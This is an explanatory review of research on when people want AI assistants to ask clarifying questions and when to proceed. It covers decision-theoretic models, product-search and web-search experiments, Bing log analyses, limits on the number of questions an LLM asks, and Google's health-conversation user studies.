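# User studies of when people want AI systems to ask and when to proceed

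## Asking, assuming and offering options

People often give AI systems underspecified requests, which leave out information that would change what counts as a good result. The system can ask for the missing information, make an assumption, or show several results and let the person choose. Each option takes some of the person's time or attention, or risks a bad result. Researchers have therefore studied people using or judging such systems to find out when they want the system to ask and when they want it to proceed.

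*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that doesn't state the traveller's budget, preferred departure time or tolerance for layovers. An assistant that can buy tickets has four ways to respond.

- It can put a clarifying question to the user, which is a question meant to obtain missing information about the request: would a lower fare make up for a layover?
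- It can make a silent assumption. It picks a non-stop morning flight and never mentions that the hour was its own choice.
- It can make a stated assumption. It picks the same flight but reports that it assumed a non-stop morning departure, so that the user can correct it.
- It can offer options, for instance a cheap flight with a layover, a non-stop one in the morning and a non-stop one at night, and let the user choose.

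These responses differ in when the user has to do some work. The user has to answer a clarifying question before seeing any results. Options come later and let the user compare actual flights instead of describing a preference in the abstract. A user who reads a stated assumption has to act only if it is wrong. If the system doesn't state its assumption, the user does nothing until they discover a mistake, which may not happen until they reach the airport.

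In a confirmation request, such as "Shall I buy the 8:10 for $640?", the system has already chosen a plan or an action and pauses for the user to approve it. This differs from a clarifying question such as "Morning or evening?", which the system uses to get a fact that only the user has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, illustrates a confirmation request that includes a stated assumption, using another London trip. The user names the dates, the airport and the district, and the assistant lists the bookings it intends to make, mentions that it assumes a non-stop flight, proposes a limit of $4,000 and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI also warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach people to approve everything by habit. Evidence that people tire of confirmation requests is weak evidence about clarifying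 questions, because nobody can answer those with a reflexive yes.

OpenAI recommends different responses to different gaps in a request. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester; OpenAI considers it a mistake to ask "New York or Minnesota?" If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name several teams share, the assistant may either ask which team or answer comprehensively. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks, to fill in details on their own while keeping real-world side effects under control.

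Benchmarks that test whether agents ask for missing information tend to apply a stricter rule. Under this ask-when-uncertain standard, an agent should ask when a request lacks relevant information, and it fails if it proceeds on a guess. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that penalises needless questions as well as silent guesses.

### What a question costs and what it saves

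The idea that asking users questions has a downside is much older than today's assistants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. The fifth is to resolve important uncertainties through dialogue with the user, while weighing the risk of bothering them needlessly. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked inside the Outlook email software. It estimated from the text of an open message how likely the user was to want an appointment, then either did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

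LookOut made this choice by expected utility. Let g be the probability that the user wants the appointment, and give every outcome a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is

g × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − g) × (value of acting when the user does not),

and sums of the same form give the expected value of doing nothing and of asking. Plotted against g, each is a straight line, and the best course at any point is the highest line.

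As an invented example, suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 1 if the user wants nothing and 0.4 if the user wanted help. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it avoids bad mistakes but always interrupts. If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, doing nothing is best when g is below one third, asking is best between one third and 0.8, and acting is best above 0.8. A system that could not ask would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.625.

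The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the system should require more confidence before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, so the system should act at a lower threshold. LookOut could also avoid the choice by doing only part of the task. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a likely week and left the rest to the user, a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly.

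Horvitz addressed uncertainty about whether the user wanted help at all. Someone who sends an underspecified request has already asked for help, so doing nothing is rarely an option and the uncertainty is about which result the person wants. The comparison between asking and acting still applies.

A request usually has more than one gap, though, and then the system must also decide how many questions to ask. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this as a trade between the burden on the user and the faithful representation of the user's preferences. A task has n unstated yes-or-no details. The system asks about k of them and guesses the remaining n − k, and B is the number of wrong guesses. The user's utility is

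U = n − k − B,

so one question costs exactly as much as one wrong detail.

Guessing can work because a user's preferences are correlated. Each user in the model belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes (museum-goers and restaurant-goers on a city trip, for example) and departs from the group's taste on any given detail with a fixed probability. One answer therefore gives the system information about all the other details. With ten details and two groups of equal size, a system that asks nothing gets half the details right by chance, for a utility of 5. If users depart from their group's taste one time in ten, asking a single question raises expected utility to about 7.4. If they depart four times in ten, the answer reveals little about the other details, and asking lowers expected utility to about 4.7. The system should therefore ask in the first case but not the second, even though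 it starts out equally uncertain about every detail in both.

Average scores also don't show which users get the wrong guesses. Suppose that six details are missing, that nine in ten users belong to one group and that all users share their group's taste. A system that guesses the majority's taste scores 6 with majority users and 0 with minority users, an average of 5.4. A system that asks one question scores 5 with everybody. A system designed to maximise the average would therefore not ask, and minority users would get the wrong trip every time.

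Park and colleagues respond to this by giving more weight to users who do badly. They tested this on a data set in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, with a penalty of 0.3 for each question and 1 for a wrong guess. Asking four questions maximised the plain average. As they increased the aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. But in the theoretical model, where a question is penalised as much as a wrong detail, extreme aversion to inequality brings the best number back down to zero.

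The answers to the ten questions about sushi came from existing rankings rather than live users. The model also assumes that every user finds every question equally annoying, that every answer is correct and that the system knows how tastes are distributed. Any of these assumptions could fail with live users.

For most purposes a cruder rule will do. The following is an illustration and does not come from any of these works. An assistant should ask when

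q × p × L > c,

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong result, q is the chance that the user gives a usable answer, and c is the cost of the question. The left side is the loss that the question can be expected to prevent.

Let p = 0.3, q = 0.8 and c = 1 minute. If a wrong result takes 20 minutes to fix, asking saves an average of 0.8 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.8 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong result takes 2 minutes to fix, asking saves only 0.48 minutes, less than the minute the question takes, so the assistant should proceed. The break-even point is a fix that takes a little over 4 minutes. The assistant is equally uncertain in both cases, so under the ask-when-uncertain standard it would do the same thing in each.

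Dong and colleagues use a fuller version of the same comparison. Their assistant simulates the possible answers to each candidate question, calculates how much the answer would improve its best action on average, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a set penalty per question. Under this method, a question that would greatly reduce uncertainty but leave the final action unchanged has no value.

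The harm from a wrong result depends heavily on what the user can do about it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares asking first with acting first and taking a correction afterwards. When corrections were easy to make, it often calculated that asking had no benefit. Stating an assumption also invites a correction, but it reduces the harm only for users who notice it. The experiment could not show how many users would notice, because a language model played the user, answering the agent's questions and supplying the corrections.

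Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the burden of a question into the interruption, the time the person spends answering and the delay while the task waits. These add up quickly when one person supervises several agents, because the others have to wait while the person answers one. An agent that can work on other parts of the task in the meantime can sometimes do better by asking early, since waiting then delays it little. As for q, a user may have no settled preference to report; a sweater-shopping study in *Beyond expert users* (2026) gave participants four ways to respond to each question, only one of which was a direct answer.

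All of this work uses a hand-set penalty for asking a question. Measuring how much an interruption or a wrong guess burdens people requires experiments with them.

### What the studies measure

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to collect. Participants use a system and then rate it, usually on several scales, because a question can improve one aspect of the experience and worsen another. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared two assistants for health questions and asked participants to rate helpfulness, the relevance of the questions, tailoring to their situation, understanding of their goal, ease of use and efficiency. An assistant that asks many questions might score higher on tailoring and lower on efficiency. Such ratings cannot establish whether the answer was right, because participants have no reason to mark down an error they cannot spot.

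Studies usually measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After the task, participants give ratings on six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of these ratings. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a major venue for research on human-computer interaction, used NASA-TLX.

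The single workload score is popular, but it can hide the effect of a clarifying question. A good question may increase mental demand and reduce frustration, leaving the average almost unchanged even though the experience is quite different. The separate subscales are more informative. Many researchers also log behaviour, such as how many minutes participants spend or how many messages they type. Logs do not depend on memory, but a long pause over an answer could mean either careful reading or confusion.

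Trust and reliance need more careful definition because people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it, while reliance is the use of a system's output as it stands, which they measure by watching what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for distinguishing the two because a person may highly trust a system that agrees with them without having properly assessed its advice. A third quantity, checking, is the reading, comparing and questioning a user does before accepting an output.

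*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a common measure of reliance called the switch rate. Participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the switch rate is how often they adopt the AI's answer when the two disagree. Switching is good if the AI is right and bad if it is wrong, so researchers call accepting incorrect recommendations over-reliance and rejecting correct ones under-reliance. Users who ask for a travel plan rarely have their own plan first, so the natural measure there is whether they accept the AI's plan unchanged. To tell sensible acceptance from careless acceptance, experimenters have to know where the plan's errors are, and the most reliable way is to insert the errors themselves.

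### Comparing groups and comparing conditions

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one version of the system, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every version, and researchers compare each person's responses across versions. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because someone who rates generously does so for every version, which cancels out in the comparison. Its weakness is carry-over, because someone who has just answered one assistant's questions about a medical worry knows better what to tell the next. The health study had everyone use both assistants in random order, which spreads carry-over evenly between them but does not remove it.

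*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. Half of its 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half received the response directly. Everyone worked through three everyday decisions, such as a choice of earbuds or a dinner for friends. One of the three responses met every requirement in the written brief, and the other two each broke one. For the group that answered questions, one error was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on and the other was in a part that none had, so the researchers could compare the same person's reaction to both. The instructions promised a small bonus for careful answers but never mentioned errors. A warning would have prompted people to look for mistakes and distorted the measure of how much they check on their own.

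The same work illustrates why people's accounts of their own behavior are a poor substitute for observing it. Of the 180 participants, 143 reported that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI. In an earlier pilot, 21 other people each reviewed one response that broke a stated requirement and one that misreported a source. Six identified the broken requirement and one identified the misreported source. The pilot involved different people, and some may have checked and still missed the error, so it does not prove that the 143 were wrong about themselves.

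People's attitudes can also differ from their actions because the two have different causes. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI, citing invented facts and shallow reasoning, but still relied on it heavily. Their trust depended on how competent they thought it was, while their reliance depended more on social factors, including the barriers to approaching a human expert.

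People may say they want clarifying questions but find them unwelcome in practice. Someone answering a survey item about whether assistants should ask before they act can say yes without being interrupted, and probably pictures a sensible question about something important. The real question may arrive in the middle of other work and concern a detail the person does not care about. Behaviour reflects that burden better than a survey can, but it needs interpretation, since a participant who accepts an answer unchanged may be content with it or may hardly have read it.

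## How many questions people will answer, and how much their quality matters

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) studied the burden of questions by letting users of an online shopping system stop answering whenever they liked and seeing how many questions they answered. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such systems in simulation, assuming that shoppers would answer every question correctly.

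Each participant picked a familiar category of Amazon products, and the system chose a random product from it for them to find. The participant read the product's title and description, looked at a picture, and could ask for a different product if this one was unclear. Then the product disappeared from the screen and the system began asking questions of the form "Is [some feature] relevant to the product you are looking for?" The participant clicked yes, no or not sure. After each answer, the screen showed the next question and pictures of the sixteen products the system now ranked highest.

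The system always chose the question that came closest to splitting the likely products in half. If every split were even and every answer correct, seven questions would narrow about 2,000 products to the sixteen shown on the screen. A wrong answer pushes the right product down the ranking, and the system needs more questions to bring it back up.

Zou and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways to see how much such mistakes matter. For 53 participants, the system used the correct answer to each question, whatever the person had clicked, and for another 48 it used the person's own answers.

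| Result in Zou and colleagues | System used correct answers | System used the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, mean | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Seconds per answer, mean (median) | 7.1 (5.0) | 6.2 (4.1) |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
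| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Found the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |
| Found it unhelpful | 10.7% | 28% |

### When people stop answering

Most people in the first condition stopped because they had found the product, so the median of seven mainly reflects how many questions the search needed, rather than the limit of people's patience. The mean is higher because a few searches ran very long, up to 48 questions. Zou and colleagues conclude that people will answer 11 to 21 questions "but not many more than that". It is well supported, at least for their participants, that people will answer that many. The evidence for the upper limit is weaker, because the people who had found their product never showed how much further they would have gone. Asked directly in the exit questionnaire, about half said they were willing to answer six to ten.

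In the second condition, the number of questions nearly doubled, the share of participants who stopped from fatigue rose from 14% to 34%, and the share who complained of irrelevant questions tripled. But these participants were also making less progress, because their own mistakes had misdirected the system's search. Fourteen questions that visibly narrow the search may be less tiring than seven that don't, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more questions from the effect of less progress.

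Ordinary shoppers would probably give up sooner than the study's participants. Zou and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only workers with "Master" status, which the platform grants for consistently good work. The workers were paid a flat $2.50, which gave them some reason to finish quickly, but they also had a reputation to protect, which was a reason to do the job properly. They had to find one particular product, while a shopper at home can settle for something similar or close the page.

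Participants also had no search box or filters, so answering the next question was the only way to make progress. They had just read a description of what they were looking for, whereas a real shopper may have to work out a preference before answering. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was artificial and add that the system's novelty may have made people more willing to answer.

People may be more patient when the problem is their own and matters to them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, people with questions about their own health valued being asked for context even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

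Participants in the first condition spent only about seven seconds answering each question, or some 80 seconds per search on average, and 98% of participants called the questions easy. If time were all that mattered, questions like these would nearly always be worth asking. Suppose that a system has a 30% chance of guessing wrong and that 73% of answers are correct, as in the first condition. A seven-second question then saves time on average if a wrong guess would waste more than about 32 seconds of the user's time. Yet a third of the people in the second condition, who answered slightly faster, stopped because they were tired of answering, so time can't be the only burden that questions impose.

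### Wrong answers

Participants wrongly answered between one in eight and one in six questions, although they had read the product description shortly before. The error rate among all the workers was probably higher, because Zou and colleagues removed those who seemed to be answering at random.

Some people made many more errors than others, and people answered a small set of questions wrong almost every time, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous. For example, two careful people could read the same product description and disagree about whether an extracted keyword is "relevant" to the product. Replacing a few bad questions might therefore remove a good part of the errors.

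The error rate stayed roughly level as the questions went on. Tired people seem to have quit rather than clicked carelessly, though it is also possible that the careless ones left early. Response times barely differed between correct and wrong answers. People took an average of 6.6 seconds to answer correctly, 7.1 seconds to answer wrongly, and 10.8 seconds to choose "not sure". A system could learn to detect doubt from a pause, but most wrong answers came from people who did not hesitate.

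Errors add up over a long series of questions. If each answer independently had a 12.2% chance of being wrong, a search with the median fourteen questions would contain at least one wrong answer 84% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because of the clustering. Wrong answers still lowered ratings. When the system used correct answers, 84% of participants gave four or five stars out of five, compared with 54% when it used their own answers. A simulated user who always answers perfectly reproduces only the condition with correct answers.

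An extra question may therefore give the system a missing fact, or a false one that it then treats as the user's wish. A system that asks many questions needs some way to notice a contradiction and go back. The system in this experiment had problems because it lacked one.

Another product-search study suggests that asking more questions can improve the results but leave people less happy. In *Ask or Recommend*, Ma, Zou and colleagues had 196 students and staff from two universities play customers and shopping assistants in text chats, with the assistants searching Amazon's catalogue. Conversations with more clarifying questions turned up more relevant products, but the customers rated those conversations lower. The assistants asked only 291 questions in 904 conversations, so at least two thirds of the conversations had none.

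The difficulty of the request could explain much of this. Someone who wants something obscure will be asked more questions and is also more likely to leave disappointed, even if every question helped. The same problem affects the finding on timing. When the assistant's question followed the customer's opening greeting, satisfaction averaged 4.84 out of 5 and 95% of customers found their product. When it came after the customer had responded to another question or recommendation, the figures were 4.17 and 67%. Early questions may well be better, but a conversation that still needs questions later on has usually already gone badly.

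### Good and poor questions in sequence

The complaints about irrelevance suggest that people care about the quality of questions, which a count doesn't measure. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested this in web search by controlling the quality of each question and the order in which people saw them.

The 89 participants, recruited online, chose from four search tasks, such as gathering information about Bellevue, Washington, before a holiday. One group used an ordinary search page, while the other also had a panel at the top with a question and up to five clickable answers. Clicking an answer added it to the query. Participants could also ignore the panel and type a new query, after which another question appeared.

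Two experts wrote the questions and sorted them into three levels of quality. Zou and colleagues kept six questions for each task, using only those where users in a pilot study agreed with the experts. For the Bellevue task, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and the answers included the city in Washington. A middling question asked whether the user needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A poor one asked what the user would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

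People clicked an answer on 151 of the 239 occasions when a good question appeared, and on 76 of the 297 when a poor one did. A poor question also seemed to affect what people did afterwards. On a results page with a good question, people stayed for an average of 31 seconds if the previous question had been good. If it had been poor, they stayed for 18 seconds and saved about half as many results. People were most likely to engage with the first question of a session, so a poor first question wastes the time when they are most willing to look.

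A good question did little to make up for an earlier poor one. Average satisfaction was 2.97 out of 5 when people saw two poor questions and 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one. When the good question came first, satisfaction was 3.28 if a poor one followed and 3.33 if another good one did. People who saw no questions also averaged 3.33. Zou and colleagues describe the later good question as alleviating the harm, and the share of people who called the system helpful did rise, from 48% to 56%. But satisfaction rose by only 0.07 points, and the average number of correct results people saved barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.64.

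It is also hard to compare the effects of different orders of good and poor questions. A session with several questions could count under more than one pattern. For example, a session with a poor question, then a good one, then another poor one fits three of the four patterns. Every new search also brought a new question, so the people who saw many questions were often those having trouble finding what they wanted.

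The last comparison is the most useful for system designers. In some sessions, the page showed a question with every search. In others, it showed only questions of one quality level and left the panel out of the remaining searches.

| Sessions in Zou and colleagues | Satisfaction (1–5) | Called it helpful | Correct results saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3.33 | 25% | 1.7 |
| A question every time, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 62% | 1.4 |
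| Poor questions only | 3.00 | 22% | 1.9 |
| Middling questions only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Good questions only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.0 |

People were most satisfied and searched fastest when the system showed only good questions. When it asked every time, they were no more satisfied than when it asked nothing, even though some of the questions were good. So part of the benefit of good questions seems to depend on leaving out the others.

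The numbers need some caution because Zou and colleagues mark none of the satisfaction differences as statistically significant, and the 72% in the last row is consistent with a group of only 25 sessions. Satisfaction was almost as high with middling questions as with good ones, which suggests that avoiding poor questions may matter more than perfecting the rest. Sessions with only poor questions were the least satisfying, but they weren't slow, presumably because people could ignore the panel and keep searching.

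In the experiment, people had labelled the questions in advance, but a working system has to judge each question itself before the user sees it. Zou and colleagues trained a model on their data to predict whether a user would click on a given question. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 49.4% for a rule of always showing a question. Without data on how long the user's mouse had rested on the previous question, the model's accuracy fell to 51.7%. How someone treated the last question may therefore be the best clue to whether they want another, but that clue isn't available for the first question.

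### Which questions people answer in real use

Search engine records show how people respond to clarifying questions in ordinary use, rather than in an experiment where they know they are being studied. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) examined records of 74.6 million occasions on which Microsoft's search engine Bing showed a clarifying question. The question appeared between the search bar and the results, with two to five clickable answers. The researchers, all at Microsoft, reported click rates only relative to the average, so their figures show which questions got more clicks but not how many people ignored the questions altogether.

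The wording of a question made a large difference to how often people clicked. "What would you like to know about …?", which can follow almost any query, appeared most often but drew relatively few clicks. More specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" did much better. The widest gap, as much as 500%, was between "What … do you mean?" and "What are you trying to do?" Different wordings went with different queries, so some of this gap comes from what people were searching for. The number of answers offered hardly mattered. Questions with two answers got slightly fewer clicks than average, and those with three, four or five got slightly more.

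People who typed a full question were 64% more likely to click than others, and longer queries in general drew more clicks. This is a little surprising, since a longer query should leave less to clarify. Perhaps people who bother to write a sentence are more willing to continue the exchange, which would be encouraging for assistants that people already address in sentences.

Zamani and colleagues also compared ambiguous queries, which could refer to quite different things, with faceted ones, which have a clear subject but several sides the person might care about. People were about twice as likely to click on the question when the query was faceted. This is probably because an ambiguous query often has one dominant meaning that the top results already cover, so the user can see the right results without answering. OpenAI's advice to assume that a question about Rochester means the one in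 New York rests on the same idea. Ambiguous wording is therefore a poor guide to whether people want a question about their request.

One exception was a question that offered several versions of Windows. It attracted many clicks even though people chose Windows 10 over ten times as often as the others. Zamani and colleagues suggest that some users realise only after searching that they should have named the version. In about 7% of cases where people used the panel, they clicked more than one answer, which looks more like browsing than clearing up a misunderstanding.

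Zamani and colleagues counted a search as unsatisfying if the user quickly left a result or soon typed a similar query. By this measure, sessions in which people used the question panel had 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall. But people chose whether to click, and Bing showed questions only for certain queries, so the two groups of searches differed from the start. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not completely representative.

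Bing's questions were also rarely bad. Trained annotators rated 7.1% of a sample of 2,000 as bad, 86.5% as fair and 6.4% as good. In the web-search experiment, nearly 40% of the questions shown were deliberately poor. The standards differed, but the experiment probably showed people far more bad questions than a commercial search engine would.

All these systems are simpler than a current assistant. Apart from the human shopping assistants, they asked short questions from templates or a prepared list, and people replied with a click. The search results also stayed in view. An assistant built on a large language model (LLM) can ask about anything, and users write their replies, so each question may be more useful but also more work. The early studies are better evidence that irrelevant questions discourage people than of how many questions people will now tolerate.

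### Varying the number of questions an LLM assistant asks

Few experiments have varied how many questions an LLM assistant asks a real person. Zheng and colleagues compared asking two questions with asking none, which doesn't show the effect of asking a third or a sixth. In much other recent work, a language model plays the user.

The closest to a direct test is a small experiment in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4. One answered immediately, and the other first asked up to three, five or seven questions, depending on the participant's group. All 24 participants put three questions to each chatbot, but each group had only eight people.

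The researchers supplied the topics, which came from an online forum. Some were topics people like to discuss, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one. Others were questions people would rather have answered, such as where to watch a television series. For the discussion topics, satisfaction was 3.64 out of 5 with an immediate answer, 3.44 after three questions, 3.57 after five and 4.33 after seven. For the others, it was 4.36 with an immediate answer and between 4.13 and 4.20 after questions.

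The evidence that seven questions are better than three is weak. The high score comes from twelve conversations, and its difference from the score for an immediate answer is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041) and would not remain so after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Outside raters who read the conversations saw little difference in quality between the lengths. The contrast between the two kinds of topic is more believable because participants gave reasons for it. Several said they would want a direct answer to a simple question or when in a hurry, and a longer exchange for a complex or personal matter.

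In pilot sessions for the same work, ten or more questions per topic pushed the study past an hour and a half and tired people out, so Huang and colleagues stopped at seven. Each person worked through several topics in a row, so this limit applies to a long laboratory session and is only weak evidence of how many questions people will answer for a single request.

People will sometimes answer far more questions when they see a purpose in answering. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) tested an LLM that interviewed patients, and people who knew them, about symptoms. Eleven of the 30 interviews ended early. Patients stopped only two of those because of the time, each after more than an hour, and another seven ended because the chatbot mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. The complaints were mostly about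 how the chatbot asked its questions. Some questions repeated earlier ones, some used undefined terms, and some combined two or three questions.

That last complaint shows a weakness in counting questions, since an assistant can stay under any limit by asking more in each message. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that also accounts for what the assistant asks. Each message that asks the user for something adds a penalty of one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A question is worth asking if the answer is needed, is missing from the conversation, can't be looked up and is something the user can supply. For example, it is worth asking whether a customer would accept a particular replacement, but not asking them to confirm their only order.

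To check the measure against human judgement, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of customer-service conversations and decided which in each pair was more tiring. When one conversation had more questions, they picked it in only 62.5% of their clear choices. When both had the same number, they picked the one that scored higher on the measure 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and their length for almost none.

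This is the most direct recent evidence that quality matters more than number, but it comes from two people who read transcripts rather than answering the questions during a working day. Zhang and colleagues also chose equal-count pairs that clearly differed in burden, and the pairs differed much more in how useful their questions were than in how hard they were to read. Reading difficulty may therefore matter more than the result suggests.

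The kind of question people find worthwhile may also depend on the task. Someone drafting a speech may enjoy a question that would frustrate someone returning a pair of shoes. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), people requested one-page documents from an LLM that asked questions before writing. They valued open-ended questions that made them think, or that offered a new angle on the request, more than questions that only gathered information. Some of those open-ended questions would look avoidable if judged by whether the system needed a missing fact.

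Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight LLMs could ask, with another model playing the customer. A limit of three cut the measured burden by 36% and kept 80% of the improvement that came from asking. A limit of one cut the burden by 73% but kept only 49% of the improvement. Questions beyond the third brought about half as much improvement per unit of burden as the average question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found a similar pattern in airline and retail tasks, where allowing some questions raised the success rate but too many became counterproductive. It attributes this to redundant exchanges that clutter the conversation and distract the agent, not to the limits of human patience.

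No single limit on questions suits every system. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and improved its score by 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked an average of 1.6 and improved by 31.9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better a model is at asking, the more questions it should be allowed.

Limiting the number of questions also doesn't make an assistant ask the useful ones it misses. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the simulated customer withheld about seven requirements, such as a size or a maximum price. The models discovered only 31% of these requirements, even with no limit on their questions.

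## Whether people will wait for an answer while the assistant asks

An assistant that has questions for the user can wait for a reply before answering, or it can give a provisional answer at once and ask its questions alongside it. The best evidence on which approach people prefer comes from the four studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, by Rory Sayres, Yuexing Hao and colleagues at Google. All 163 participants asked about their own health. In each of the first three studies, ten to twelve people took part in one-hour interviews. They tried two assistants in random order while a researcher asked what they expected and why they typed what they did. The team revised its assistant after each round.

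### Questions before any answer

The ten people in Study 1 wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. They tried two assistants, both of which asked questions. The first listed possible causes immediately and put its questions underneath. The second had instructions to ask questions for four to ten turns before naming any cause. Eight of the ten people preferred the second assistant, even though it made them wait for an answer.

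One participant compared being asked questions to talking to a doctor and felt more confident in an assistant that asked for more information "before jumping right into an answer". Another was glad not to have to work out how much information to give, a benefit that doesn't depend on the answer improving.

The two assistants differed in more than timing. In the published examples, the one that delayed its answer asked one short question per message. A person whose eyes watered in front of the television learned the likely cause, dry eye, after four questions that each took a few words to answer. The other assistant's first message contained three possible causes, advice on when to seek urgent care and three questions. Some participants may simply have liked the shorter messages. Conversations took 4 to 16 turns with the assistant that delayed its answer and 2 to 6 with the other, but participants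 had set aside an hour for the session, so they were not in a hurry.

Delay by itself seems to put off few people. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answers took about twice as long as usual, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by a little over one percentage point, from an average of about 23%. Visitors were about as likely as usual to return within a week. These visitors only had to wait, probably for seconds. An assistant that asks first makes people work during the wait, but Study 1 suggests that many will do so willingly when the work feels like progress on their own problem.

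### Questions that people overlook

Study 2 recruited people with other kinds of health questions, such as how to treat or manage a condition they knew they had. Google's researchers thought these questions needed less narrowing down, so the new version of their assistant answered immediately and also asked questions. The eleven participants compared it with the underlying model, which had no special training to ask questions. Six preferred the new version, three preferred the underlying model and one had no preference.

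However, only one participant in ten directly answered any of the assistant's questions. In Study 1, nine in ten had answered questions that came below an immediate answer, so giving an answer first doesn't by itself stop people from replying. The length and layout of the messages seem to explain the difference. The answers in Study 2 were longer, and the questions were sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Participants scanned for the parts they wanted and often missed the questions. Those who noticed them didn't always think the assistant needed a reply, and one took them for "rhetorical questions" to think about in private.

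When the researchers asked about the length of the answers, participants tended to say they valued it, even though the length hid the questions from them.

Instead of replying, participants typed their own questions. One asked about treatments for perimenopause, then about the risks and benefits of hormone replacement therapy, which the answer had mentioned. In response to an answer that was too general, a woman with osteoporosis told the assistant that she was 56 and that it should be more specific. A provisional answer can therefore prompt people to give some of the context that a clarifying question is meant to get, because it shows them what the assistant has failed to take into account.

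The change of topics may also explain some of the silence. Someone who asks about the best diet for a healthy scalp has less reason to answer a series of questions than someone with an unexplained pain. Similarly, the participants who preferred the ordinary model said they didn't need the assistant to narrow anything down and were usually finished after one or two turns.

People can overlook questions within a list, too. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) examined interviews conducted by an AI system and found that 28.7% of the turns that asked a question asked two or more. Interviewees often answered only the first. In a transcript from the Google studies, the assistant asked a man with a high platelet count three questions at a time, and he answered one each time. He didn't mention until his fourth reply that he was already taking a drug for the condition, which the assistant then called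 very important information. Asking three questions in one message saves little time if the user answers only one.

### Questions beside the answer

Study 3 tested a new assistant designed to keep the immediate answer without burying the questions, which always appeared in the same place. Twelve people with symptoms to explain compared two layouts. One showed the answer above the questions in a single column. The other showed the conversation and questions on the left of the screen and the answer in a separate column on the right. Six people preferred two columns, four preferred one, and one had no preference. Those who preferred two columns found the exchange more natural, while those who preferred one found it less confusing to see the answer directly under what they had asked.

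The researchers built two versions of the right-hand column, one that showed the answer from the start and one that hid it until the user clicked a button. All the participants wanted the answer visible, and some had not realised that the button would open it. In Study 1, by contrast, most people were happy to go without an answer for several turns. One possible explanation is that people will wait while an assistant works towards an answer but see no point in having to uncover one that it has already written.

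For Study 4, the researchers settled on a design they call the Wayfinding AI and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Google had built it from. According to Google's summary of *Towards Better Health Conversations*, the Wayfinding AI asks up to three questions per turn, gives its best answer so far, and explains how the user's latest reply has changed that answer. It used the two-column layout with the answer always visible, while Gemini used an ordinary single column.

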